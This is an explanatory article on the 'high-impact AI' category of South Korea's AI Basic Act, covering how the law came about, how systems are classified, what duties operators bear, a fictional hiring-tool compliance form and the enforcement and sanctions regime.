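# The "high-impact AI" category in South Korea's AI Basic Act

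## What the Act regulates and where the category came from

High-impact AI is a legal category in South Korea's AI Basic Act (Act No. 20676, also translated as the AI Framework Act), which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. The category covers AI systems that are used in listed sensitive areas, such as medical devices, hiring, lending and transport, and that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Much of the Act supports the AI industry with training data, data centres and help for start-ups. A smaller part puts duties on companies, and the high-impact provisions are the core of that part.

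A business that sells a high-impact AI system has to manage its risks, plan how to explain its results, assign people to oversee it and keep records. A business whose AI falls outside every regulated class has almost no duties under the Act. If an AI system turns someone down for a loan, the high-impact label determines whether anyone had to take those precautions beforehand.

### Three regulated classes

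Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that the Act regulates only high-impact AI, generative AI and high-performance AI. Each class has a different test. A system is high-impact because of where it is used and how it can affect people. A system is generative if it produces text, sound, images or video by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. Companies behind generative systems must tell users about the AI and label its output.

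To count as high-performance AI, a system must reach a threshold of 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) over the whole of its training. It must also use state-of-the-art technology and carry a risk of broad and significant effects on life, safety or rights, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) by Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University. Jie reports that in January 2026 the government believed no model in the world met the criteria, although Park cites outside estimates that put two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, at several times the compute threshold.

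One system can fall into more than one class. Imagine a loan-assessment assistant built on a very large language model. It writes text, so it is generative. It helps to decide who gets credit, so it may be high-impact. If the system also meets the compute threshold and the other two conditions, it is high-performance as well, and a separate set of safety duties applies. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, counts this doubling of requirements among the law's sources of confusion. (Lee gives the threshold in operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed. The legal test is the total.)

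### Operators, users and affected persons

The Ministry of Science and ICT administers the Act. The Act defines the category and the duties, and a presidential decree, called the enforcement decree, fills in the details and is legally binding. The ministry's guidelines rank below both and explain how the ministry reads the law. Companies have good reason to follow them because the ministry would also investigate a breach, but Park points out that the guidelines do not bind the courts.

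The duties fall only on AI business operators, which can be companies, individuals or public bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, describes two types in *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Developing operators develop AI and provide it to others, and utilizing operators offer products or services built on that AI. A user is anyone who receives an AI product or service. An affected person is anyone whose life, physical safety or fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects, even if they never use it.

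If a bank buys credit-scoring software from a supplier and runs it on loan applicants, the supplier is a developing operator and the applicants are affected persons. The ministry's guidelines imply that the bank is only a user, although on a plain reading it looks like a utilizing operator, because it offers a service (lending) built on somebody else's AI. Park explains the ministry's reading with the example of hiring software. The developer counts as both kinds of operator, a firm that resells the software unchanged counts as a utilizing operator, and a company that screens candidates with it is only a user. By the same reasoning, the bank owes no operator's duties for the scoring software, and the supplier has to protect the bank as a user. This would probably change if the bank put an AI loan adviser into its app, since the bank would then be providing an AI service itself and the customer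 would be the user.

Civil society groups raised this problem in October 2024, while the bills were still pending. In a joint opinion, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy asked whether a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI was an operator or a user. They asked the same about a welfare agency that uses AI to decide who qualifies for benefits, and whether the user in that case was the agency or the claimant. The Act as passed defines the affected person, but the distinction between operator and user is about as unclear as it was in the bills.

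### The first attempt, 2019 to 2024

The government put an AI law on its agenda in the National AI Strategy of December 2019. By Park's account, the ministry gave the drafting to one of its agencies, the National Information Society Agency, and convened a task force of lawyers and scholars four times between 2020 and 2023. On 1 July 2021, Jeong Pil-mo and 22 other members of the National Assembly introduced a bill for "the promotion of artificial intelligence and the creation of a foundation for trust". More bills followed, and on 14 February 2023 a subcommittee approved a consolidated text that used the term "high-risk domain AI" for the heavily regulated class.

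The consolidated bill also contained the 2019 strategy's principle of "allow first, regulate later", under which new AI would be lawful by default and the state would step in afterwards if it had to. Activist groups attacked the clause in March 2023. In August the National Human Rights Commission recommended that the Assembly delete it and add a human rights impact assessment. The bill stalled and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024. Park blames the activists' challenge and the Commission's objections. Future of Privacy Forum also cites uncertainty around the April 2024 general election.

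The final Act does not contain the clause, but it is not quite clear when it was removed. Park dates its removal to the review of the bills in the next Assembly, while the four groups wrote in October 2024 that the previous Assembly had already deleted it after their protests. Both may be right, because the groups also complained that two of the new bills included it again.

### What each side wanted

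The ministry wanted to pass a law soon, mainly to promote the industry. In May 2024 Lee Jong-ho, then the minister, warned that the opportunity would be lost if the bill did not pass that month. Park accuses the ministry of rent-seeking, in the sense of pursuing authority for its own sake. The half of the ministry that handles AI policy descends from the old telecoms regulator, and a single law for AI in every industry would extend its authority into fields where other agencies compete for control. Park also reports informal hints from officials that their real aim was a legal basis for promoting AI. On this account, the ministry accepted the regulatory provisions in exchange for support from activist groups and progressive lawmakers.

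Park has taken part in this dispute as well as written its history. In 2021 Park advised the ministry against copying the EU, and Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, argued for rules fitted to each use of AI instead of one general law. Park also served on the presidential AI council, which has since told the ministry to amend the Act, and chaired a subcommittee whose draft became the prototype for that instruction. The subcommittee was part of a committee of 65 experts described in Asia Business Daily's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. Ministry grants helped fund Park's 2026 article, so its criticism of the ministry is directed at a funder. The evidence of haste is on the public record, but the charge of rent-seeking deserves less confidence because it relies on Park's reading of the ministry's history and on unnamed officials. Park also concedes that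 the government faced a more innocent pressure, since Korean media and voters tend to turn on it when an accident happens and no law was in place to punish those responsible.

Naver and Kakao, South Korea's big domestic platforms, supported the Act's promotion of AI but worried about the regulation that came with it. Companies also disliked the Act's vagueness. The Business Software Alliance, a lobby whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, had asked in 2021 for clearer definitions of "user", "AI business operator" and "high-risk AI", and warned against turning ethical principles into legal rules. MyDaily reported in December 2024 that firms still found "high-impact AI" too unclear to plan around and feared that the label would burden established fields such as self-driving cars and medical devices. Still, an imperfect law had some appeal over none, and Asia Business Daily's *Only the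 National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* reported that the industry welcomed the end of the uncertainty.

The civil society groups wanted a law much closer to the EU's. In a joint opinion, they called for bans on some uses of AI, penalties for operators who neglect their duties, compulsory impact assessments, an independent regulator, and rights to an explanation and a remedy for people affected by AI decisions. They distrusted the ministry as a regulator because they thought it favoured promoting the industry and showed little interest in safety or human rights. The Commission largely shared their position.

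The groups got none of the bans they wanted. Lee Hae-min, an opposition lawmaker and former Google employee who helped to shape the Act, answered them in an interview, Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. Lee argued that regulation has to be practical, that "you cannot regulate imagination", and that a framework law should stay flexible and leave the specifics to later statutes. The argument for flexibility is reasonable, but the remark about imagination overlooks the groups' examples, which included a face database that the American company Clearview AI had already built from pictures scraped off the internet.

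### The merger of 2024 and the new name

The new Assembly soon had many AI bills before it. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a law firm's note on the Act's passage, lists nineteen that went into the final text: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two joint bills. The Future of Privacy Forum counts twenty. The Assembly's science and ICT committee merged the bills on 26 November 2024. *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (Yoo, 2024) reports that the vote was unanimous. During the merger, the term "high-risk" became "high-impact".

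There are two explanations for the change. One is a reason of principle that Lee Hae-min, who proposed the new term, gave to Asia Business Daily. Lee said the areas covered would be much the same under either name, but a law about impact is concerned with everyone AI affects, not only its users. Lee's example was a celebrity whose voice a company uses to train a voice model. This is an odd example because voice cloning is not among the Act's listed areas. The new name also reflects Lee's aim more than the Act's duties do. On Park's reading, the impact assessment is the only obligation in the Act that protects affected persons as such.

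Park traces the term to Canada. *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* (Sookman, 2023) describes the Canadian government's proposed AI and Data Act, which would have regulated "high impact" systems, and Park credits that bill with a serious influence on the Korean law. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The terminology of AI regulation* says that the EU measures risk while the Canadian bill measures harm, which is close to the contrast Lee drew. The two explanations are compatible, since a lawmaker with a reason to avoid "risk" could find an alternative term in the Canadian bill. Park cites no drafting record for the link, though, so it seems best to treat the borrowing as likely rather than proven. The Canadian bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, eleven days after the Korean vote.

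The definition changed along with the name. Nearly all the bills that the four groups reviewed regulated "high-risk domain AI", and the groups objected that not every system in a risky field is itself risky. The enacted wording, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, meets that objection by requiring that a system both work in a listed area and have the potential for significant impact. The Act also covers student assessment, which the groups had asked for and which was missing from the list that most of the bills shared. It has no separate entries for emotion recognition, elections or immigration, which they had also asked for.

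### Passage and entry into force

The Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the merged bill on 17 December 2024. Its chair wanted to pass the law first and fix it later by amendment, and Yoo Sang-im, by then the minister, took a similar position. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party suggested adding military AI to the high-impact category, and Yoo replied that separate legislation could cover it. Park Jun-tae of the ruling People Power Party objected that the merged text gave the ministry investigative powers that were not in the original bills. Those powers partly met the groups' demand for enforcement.

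The full Assembly passed the Act on 26 December with what IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* calls overwhelming bipartisan support, during the crisis over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025, and the ministry had a year to write the detailed rules. It planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June but did so in September. A bill from Hwang Jung-a, a lawmaker and former scientist, to delay enforcement by three years failed in committee. The ministry instead adopted a grace period of at least a year on investigations and fines. It issued the final enforcement decree on 21 January 2026 and the guidelines the next day, when companies had to start complying.

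## How a system is judged to be high-impact

A system is high-impact under Article 2(4) only if it is used in a listed area and has the potential to significantly affect or endanger people. A companion chatbot could seriously harm a lonely user, but companionship is not a listed area. A program that plans a hospital's cleaning rota may be used in a listed area without endangering anyone.

### The listed areas

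In CSET's translation, the list has ten specific entries:

- the supply of energy
- the production of drinking water
- the provision and use of health care
- the development and use of medical devices, including digital ones
- the safe management and operation of nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of biometric information, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations or arrests
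- judgments or evaluations that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a public service
- the assessment of pupils in early childhood, elementary and secondary education

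Eight of the ten entries borrow a definition from another statute. The Medical Devices Act, for example, determines what counts as a medical device. This makes parts of the list fairly precise. The education entry covers schooling only up to secondary level, so it leaves out a university that marks essays with AI. The biometric entry leaves out a shop that scans its customers' faces. The entry on judgments about individuals is much looser, because hiring and loan assessments are only examples. In the newspaper column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), Hwawoo lawyer Lee Keun-woo describes it as the widest way into the category.

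An eleventh entry lets the government add areas by presidential decree if they also have a significant impact on life, safety or basic rights. The government does not seem to have added any, since Lee Keun-woo was still telling companies in August 2026 to check their systems against ten areas. The ministry proposed changes to the enforcement decree in May 2026, but those described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) concern public procurement and people with poor access to AI.

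Whether an AI system is high-impact depends on the area in which it is used, regardless of the company's industry. Lee Keun-woo gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI, which brings the system into the hiring area. Lee advises companies to list all their AI systems and compare each one with the ten areas. The same general-purpose model can therefore be high-impact for one customer and not for another. The high-impact label doesn't determine who has the duties, however, because on the ministry's reading, a car-parts maker that bought its hiring tool would be only a user.

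### How severity is weighed

The ministry revised its classification guidelines on 29 January 2026, a week after issuing them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026). Under the guidelines, an operator first checks whether the system is used in a listed area and, if so, judges how severe its effects could be. Lee Keun-woo lists the factors as the extent, gravity and frequency of the risk, what would happen if the system malfunctioned, and how much people actually intervene.

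An operator has to weigh these factors together. BKL's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's note on the September 2025 draft of the guidelines, explains that the judgment depends on how essential the rights at stake are and how much the risk to them increases. The draft recommended using measurements and indicators without relying on them entirely. It also allowed operators to consider a system's positive effects and social acceptability, which seems out of place in a test of severity. A cancer-screening tool that saves many lives can still do terrible harm to a patient whose tumour it misses. The Act already permits such a tool, as its benefits warrant, but those benefits are a poor reason to skip the precautions.

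Read literally, the statute's Korean text applies "significant" to the impact but not to the danger, so a system in a listed area that posed only a slight danger might qualify. The guidelines, however, require severity in every case. The entry on judgments about individuals also contains the words "significant impact", so an operator has to consider how severe a hiring tool's effects are even to decide whether it falls within a listed area.

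Jie reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no service in the country yet qualified as high-impact, though self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above might in future. (A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions, such as a particular district, without a human ready to take over.) Jie also describes high-impact AI as "fully automated systems" that make decisions without human intervention. This would help to explain why the government thought no service qualified, since a doctor or loan officer often makes the final decision. But Article 2(4) does not require full automation, and the guidelines treat human involvement as one factor among several. Either the ministry was applying a narrower test than the one it had written, or Jie's article simplified the ministry's explanation. The difference could determine whether a company that sells hiring software has any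 high-impact duties.

### Self-review and confirmation

Article 33 requires an operator to review whether AI is high-impact before providing it or a product or service that uses it. If necessary, the operator can then ask the ministry for confirmation. Lee Keun-woo notes that the ministry's instructions for its online form tell companies to complete their own review first and to ask only if they still need a further check.

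A company should keep a record of the review even when it concludes that its system is not high-impact. According to Lee Keun-woo, companies often miss this step. The record should show which system the company compared with which area and why it decided that the effects were not severe. Without it, the company cannot prove that it carried out the review. Lee also advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's conclusion and the documents behind it.

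To request confirmation, an operator submits documents that include overviews of the product or service and its training data. The ministry's release on the draft decree (MSIT, 2025) gave a limit of 30 days for an answer, which could be extended once by another 30 days. Lee Keun-woo, writing after the decree was final, gives no figure but warns that an answer takes considerable time and advises companies to allow for this in their launch schedules. Article 33 also lets the minister set up an expert committee to advise on requests. Companies can get free advice from the ministry's support desk beforehand, but the desk does not decide whether a system is high-impact.

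It is unclear how many companies have sought confirmation or what answers they received. The support desk's published figures count consultations, not requests for confirmation. A parliamentary audit in October 2026 dealt with staffing at the National Information Society Agency, which works on the high-impact rules for the ministry. 최 (2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* that all eight employees assigned to high-impact AI also had other duties. Kim Sun-min, an opposition lawmaker, argued that the rules would remain declaratory without a dedicated organisation and specialist staff. The agency's head more or less conceded that staffing had been inadequate and promised to consider hiring more people.

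### Hard cases

Systems used in the same area, such as hiring, can be judged differently. Lee Keun-woo compares an AI tool that corrects typing errors in résumés with one that scores and ranks applicants. The ranking tool is far more likely to be high-impact because it in effect decides who is rejected, while the typo-checker only assists the person who reads the résumé.

If a manager approves the ranking before anyone receives a rejection, the supplier might argue that a human made the decision. Lee Keun-woo thinks this defence is weak if the manager simply adopts the AI's order, and adds that a system with only an approval button leaves evidence that the human involvement was a formality. This view is persuasive because the rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether or not somebody clicked the button. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only fully automated systems count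 as high-impact.

Real cases will often fall between copying a ranking and ignoring it, as when an employee consults an AI score and then decides. Someone then has to work out how much the score influenced the result. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, discussed such cases at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, covered by 김 (2026) in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, and wants clearer criteria for judging that influence. A supplier may find this especially difficult, since the answer depends on how its customers' staff behave after the sale.

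Insurance and investment are harder to classify because the Act does not name them. Lee Keun-woo believes that insurance underwriting, the decision whether to accept a customer, could fall under judgments about individuals. Kang asks whether setting the premium or trading shares automatically would count too. A premium is an obligation imposed on a particular person, so the wording could plausibly cover it, although a small difference in price might fail the severity test. Automated investing fits less well because the system, though it can lose someone a lot of money, usually evaluates the market rather than the investor. Kang argues only that companies should be able to predict whether a service belongs in the category, not that all of these do.

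It is also unclear whether AI used to manage staff after hiring qualifies. Lee Keun-woo thinks that AI used in performance reviews and promotions could, since these also affect a worker's rights. The case is less clear for AI that assigns shifts or delivery jobs, because a single assignment rarely changes anyone's rights, though thousands of them can determine what a worker earns.

The hardest case is a bank that builds its own AI and uses it to assess loan applications. Loan assessment is expressly on the list, but the Act's duties apply to businesses that "provide" AI or services based on it. Kang points out that the bank could say it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally. It would then be neither a developing operator nor a utilizing operator. On this argument, nobody would have duties for the bank's AI, whereas the ministry's reading at least leaves a supplier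 with duties when a bank buys its software.

The bank might then also claim that it does not have to tell applicants about the AI, and people who do not know that AI assessed them have little chance of contesting the result. Kang argues that the Act should rule out this reading, without saying that the law exempts in-house systems. The argument is strong because a bad refusal harms an applicant equally wherever the software came from.

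### Objections to the definition

Much of the criticism is that the test is too vague. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the support desk had received 461 online consultations by September 2026. Classification was the second most common topic, with 117 consultations, after transparency, with 212. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, argues that people can reasonably disagree about what "significant impact" means, and wants the criteria set out in the statute or another legally binding rule so that companies can predict how the law applies to them.

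A definition that covers both nuclear plants and job applications will arguably always need general words, and companies can get help from the guidelines, the support desk and the confirmation procedure. The Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025, in *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*, that the ministry also presented its draft decree as a clarification of the criteria. Guidelines are also easier to correct than a decree, and the ministry revised its own within a week.

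The consultation figures are weak evidence, because a help desk exists to take questions and some of the 117 may have been easy. Kang's uncertainty about whether insurance pricing is covered is stronger evidence, because Kang is a specialist. Sun is probably right that the main criteria should be in binding law, since the guidelines do not bind the courts. The worked examples could stay in the guidelines, where the ministry can update them. Kang reports that some companies are meanwhile considering their own "medium-risk" class for services that could harm consumers but may not be high-impact.

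Others think the category is too narrow, including civil society groups that had asked for more entries, such as one for immigration. In summer 2026, eleven lawmakers led by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party introduced a bill to add AI that significantly affects job placement, the allocation of tasks and personnel management. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that the bill would cover employees and other people who provide labour. It was one of nine bills to amend the Act introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Another, from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety. That bill would regulate the model itself, whereas the high-impact test is based on how the model is used.

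The existing list may cover more than it seems to, which partly answers these critics. Some immigration decisions could fall under the entry on public bodies, and promotions under the entry on judgments about individuals. The government could also add workplace management by decree, without waiting for the Assembly. At the same seminar as Kang, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service argued that lawmakers should assess the social and economic effects of new rules before adding them. Still, workers should not have to rely on a broad reading of "such as" for task allocation to be covered, and Jeon's bill would remove that doubt.

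Industry groups complain that the law is too broad. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the American technology think tank ITIF, objects to the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act defines it as an AI-based system that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions with some degree of autonomy and adaptability. ITIF argues that this could include ordinary software, even statistical models in spreadsheets. It would limit the definition to systems that use machine learning and whose parameters are unknown to the provider or user. It also wants to replace Articles 33 to 35, which cover self-review, operators' duties and impact assessments, with measurable performance standards set by the ministry responsible for each industry.

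ITIF is right that "AI-based" does little to define AI, but its complaint is much weaker for the high-impact category. A spreadsheet model that forecasts ice-cream sales is not in a listed area, and ITIF's summary of the high-impact definition omits those areas. ITIF's proposed definition could also exclude a simple credit-scoring model whose parameters the bank and its supplier both know. Such a model is easy to inspect, but an unfair refusal would harm a loan applicant just as much.

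The Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, is more concerned with in-house AI. In October 2026 it sent the ministry nineteen proposals, described in Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). It wants the law to treat AI that a company uses only for its own work differently from services for outside customers, and to count secure sharing between affiliates as internal use. The request covers only in-house AI that is not high-impact, so it is compatible with Kang's. The ministry could accept both by exempting an office assistant while keeping a bank's loan-assessment system under the law. CCIA (2025), an American technology lobby's comments on the draft decree, makes a related complaint that the Act applies the term "AI business" too broadly and inconsistently.

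The Federation also wants the guidelines to be clearer about pharmaceutical research. They exclude AI used as a research and development tool, but drug companies cannot tell whether this covers software that searches for drug candidates or predicts their toxicity. Busan Ilbo reports that the Federation has asked the ministry to list toxicity prediction before clinical trials as an example of AI that is not high-impact. This seems reasonable for early research, where a wrong prediction would usually have to go undetected in later tests before it could hurt a patient.

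### The revision of the guidelines

The ministry has begun rewriting its guidelines on confirmation and on operators' duties, partly to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. It aims to finish in January 2027 and publish the new version by the middle of that year, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). Until then, companies have to use the January 2026 version. The new guidelines could settle many of the disputed examples, including insurance pricing and drug research. They could also explain how the ministry interprets "provide", but a bank that disagreed could still go to court, so only an amendment to the Act would be certain to close that gap.

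## What operators of high-impact AI must do

An operator of high-impact AI must tell users about the AI in advance and take a set of safety measures. The operator is also expected to try to assess how the system affects people's fundamental rights, but this is not binding.

Most of the practical detail is in the ministry's guidelines on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인* (2026). They reproduce the relevant article of the enforcement decree and detailed standards that the ministry issued as an official notice. The standards repeatedly use the word "must", but Article 34(2) only allows the minister to recommend them. A company could therefore meet its duties in another way, but it would have to persuade the ministry that its way was good enough.

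### Advance notice

Article 31(1) requires both developing and utilizing operators to tell users beforehand that a product or service runs on high-impact AI. The guidelines recommend that utilizing operators also explain what the AI does, whether it makes decisions automatically, how much people intervene and how the outcome affects the user's rights. They can do this in the terms of service, on a website or in a manual.

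Article 31(1) requires operators to notify users. For example, the supplier of a hiring tool must inform the employer, but the article does not require anyone to inform the job applicants.

### The safety measures

Article 34 lists five measures, and the presidential AI council can add more by resolution. The duty guidelines divide the work roughly as follows:

| Measure | Developing operator | Utilizing operator | What the operator must publish |
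|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Risks in design, data and training | Risks in operation | Main points, including the policy and who is responsible |
| Explanation plan | Records how the system works and what data it learned from | Prepares explanations and gives them to users | Main points |
| User protection plan | Secure design, testing, technical support | Testing, monitoring, complaints, users' rights | The plan |
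| Human oversight | Builds in ways to intervene, trains utilizing operators | Intervenes when something goes wrong, trains users | Name and contact details of the person in charge |
| Documentation | Records its own measures | Records its own measures | Nothing further |

The decree lets an operator publish this information at its premises or on its website, and leave out trade secrets. Operators must also keep the documents that support all these measures for five years.

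For the risk management plan, an operator identifies possible harms to life, safety or rights and rates each by severity and likelihood. It then decides whether to remove, reduce, monitor or accept each risk, and repeats the process throughout the system's life. A small company can give this job to existing staff. Under the guidelines, those staff should be independent of the developers, which may be difficult for a company with only a few employees.

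The explanation plan covers the AI's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The guidelines suggest explaining individual decisions when they substantially affect someone's rights, and giving a general account of the system for minor outputs. They also let the developing operator decide how much of the training-data overview to pass on, so an operator could write a thorough overview but show outsiders very little of it.

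The user protection plan covers lawful data collection, protection against attacks, testing, monitoring and complaints. The ministry's standards add a plan to compensate users for harm. For human oversight, an operator decides when a person should step in and provides a way to do so, such as an emergency stop, but does not need to have someone watching the system at all times.

### Sharing the work between operators

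The decree treats a utilizing operator as having carried out the first three measures to the extent that its supplier already has, so the operator does not have to repeat that work. This exemption does not cover human oversight or documentation, so a company that resells a hiring tool unchanged still has to arrange both.

The exemption also ends if the utilizing operator makes a significant functional change. A change is significant if the result is no longer the same AI, given its performance, purpose, context and reliability. According to the duty guidelines, a company that builds a high-impact system on top of a general-purpose model becomes a developing operator. For example, a recruitment start-up that turns a general chatbot into an interview scorer cannot leave the safety measures to the chatbot's maker.

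That start-up may struggle to get the information it needs. The decree lets a utilizing operator ask a developing operator for materials, but the developing operator only has to try to cooperate, so Lee Keun-woo's advice to secure documents by contract becomes more important. A company using a free open-source model may have no contract, and the guidelines recommend that it record the model's version, look up its known weaknesses and test it from the outside.

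### When compliance with another law counts

Article 34(3) treats an operator as having taken the safety measures if it has taken equivalent ones under another law. An annex to the decree sets out when this applies. Before relying on a device approval, a maker of medical AI should therefore check whether the annex covers the medical rules it follows and which safety measures those rules replace.

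The guidelines contain tables comparing similar provisions in other laws, but the tables do not exempt anyone. The overlap is mostly partial. For instance, the Credit Information Act gives people a right to an explanation of automated credit assessments, which is close to the explanation duty but covers only credit. The security duties in the Personal Information Protection Act deal with leaks and misuse of personal data, and would do little about an AI system that misreads a scan.

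### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires operators to "endeavour" to assess a high-impact product's effects on fundamental rights before providing it. Public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed. Companies that sell to ministries or public hospitals therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to do an assessment than companies that sell only to private employers.

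The ministry's *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), its guidelines on impact assessments, quote the draft decree's list of contents. An assessment should identify:

- the people or groups the system could affect
- the fundamental rights at stake
- the social and economic effects on those rights
- how people use the system
- the indicators and method behind the assessment
- ways to prevent, reduce or repair harm
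- a plan for any improvements needed

The operator can do the assessment itself or hire somebody else to do it. In the guidelines' example, a company uses another firm's model to build software that evaluates pupils. The software company does the assessment, the school is the user, and the pupils are the affected persons whose rights matter most. Unlike most of the safety measures, the assessment is therefore mainly about people who did not buy or choose the product.

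An assessor first works out how the system operates, then imagines how it could go wrong and which rights that would affect. In one of the guidelines' scenarios, a hospital system trained on biased data factors homelessness into its judgment of how urgent a case is. A homeless patient might then wait too long for treatment, which threatens the right to life. The assessor judges how likely each scenario is and plans improvements for the most relevant ones. The guidelines recommend a new assessment if the product's core functions, or the people or rights it affects, change significantly.

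Operators can reuse evidence from other assessments, including the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, but the ministry has not yet decided when it will formally recognise those assessments. The guidelines do not treat the impact assessment under the Digital Medical Products Act as a substitute, because the food and drug safety ministry conducts it and it focuses on medical safety and effectiveness.

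### A hiring tool on paper

The duty guidelines include a completed form for AI-Career, a fictional hiring system that reviews résumés and cover letters, analyses video interviews, scores applicants and makes the final hiring decision. A tool that only ranked applicants would need much the same paperwork.

The fictional supplier, Career00, develops the system and provides it to employers online, so it is both kinds of operator and the employers are only users. (The ministry mistakenly calls these customers "utilizing operators" in the form's entry on customer surveys.) Before providing the system, Career00 must tell the employers that the system runs on high-impact AI.

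The main risk on the form is that the system disadvantages a particular group. Career00 rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and adds the two numbers. A total of 9 or 10 is critical, and 5 or 6 is low. Large-scale discrimination scores 5 for severity. If neither Career00 nor its industry has a recorded case, likelihood scores 1, and the total of 6 makes the risk low. This is a poor way to rate a new product, because discrimination in hiring is hard to notice until somebody compares many results.

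In its explanation plan, Career00 describes its models and its training data, which consists of 20,000 interview recordings. Of the people recorded, 65% are men. The form breaks the data down by sex and industry but not by age or race, even though the company's monthly fairness check is supposed to compare results by sex, age and race. An employer who wants an explanation can email or phone. Staff then retrieve the scores and the sentences and video segments behind them, and check whether bad lighting or noise distorted the result.

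The form also lets applicants ask for an explanation or a review, and it includes a promise that a human expert will look again if someone objects. This goes beyond the Act's specific duties, which do not require an operator to hear from applicants who are not its users.

Human oversight is the weakest part. If the system's confidence in a result is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.80, it displays a "low confidence" warning, but the form does not require anyone to review the decision. People re-examine a whole group's results only when the gap between groups grows too wide. The user guide forbids employers to reject anyone solely because of the AI's result, which is hard to reconcile with a system that makes the final decision automatically.

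Career00 then publishes the required summaries and the overseer's contact details, and keeps its records for five years. The form is optional, and a company can refer to documents it already has. Career00 answers "yes" to all 65 self-check questions at the end of the form, including one about whether the risk team is independent, although the chief executive chairs the risk committee and signs off the document.

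### Investigations, orders and fines

Under Article 40 of the Act as passed, the ministry can demand documents or inspect a company's premises if it finds or suspects a breach of the Article 34 duties, or if somebody reports one. If it confirms a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it.

Article 43 sets a maximum fine of KRW 30 million, roughly US$20,000. The ministry can directly fine an operator that fails to give the advance notice, or a large foreign operator that fails to appoint a required representative in South Korea. It can fine an operator that breaches Article 34 only if the operator disobeys an order.

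If Career00 did not tell employers about its AI, the ministry could fine it straight away. If Career00 had no risk management plan, the ministry would first have to investigate and order it to make one, and Career00 could avoid a fine by following the order. If Career00 skipped the impact assessment, it would face no fine but might lose public-sector customers.

The duties are in force, but the grace period suspends most enforcement until at least 22 January 2027. During that time, the ministry will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. An injured person can still sue under ordinary civil law.

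The grace period has no fixed end date, and the ministry does not plan to publish its revised guidelines until mid-2027. If the ministry began issuing fines in January, companies would have to follow guidelines that it was about to replace, which is a good reason to extend the grace period by a few months.

### Are the sanctions too weak?

The civil society groups got only some of the penalties and remedies they had asked for. The Act gives operators a chance to comply with the safety measures before they face a penalty. The fine, at most KRW 30 million, is also too small to worry a large company. An order to withdraw a product could cost far more, but the fine for ignoring that order has the same limit.

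MSIT responds that it wants to keep regulation to a minimum while companies learn the rules, and it promised them active support during the grace period. Companies had worried more about investigations than about fines. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported in April 2025 that the government might soften Article 40 through the decree, amid fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up.

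Giving companies a chance to correct mistakes is sensible while specialists still disagree about which systems are high-impact. A supplier that misjudged "significant impact" in good faith probably should not be fined. The argument is much weaker for a supplier that knows its hiring tool is high-impact and makes no plan. It could put off complying until it is investigated, which may never happen, and still avoid a fine. Direct fines for clear failures, with a limit that rises with the company's revenue, would deter large companies without ruining small ones.

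ITIF, by contrast, argues that process-based reporting duties such as those for high-impact AI add administrative work without making companies more accountable. The AI-Career form partly supports this complaint, since a company can answer "yes" 65 times and still have a system that rejects people without human review. But the records have some value, because an investigator could use five years of records of fairness checks to find out when a company learned of a problem. Without a duty to keep them, those records might not exist.

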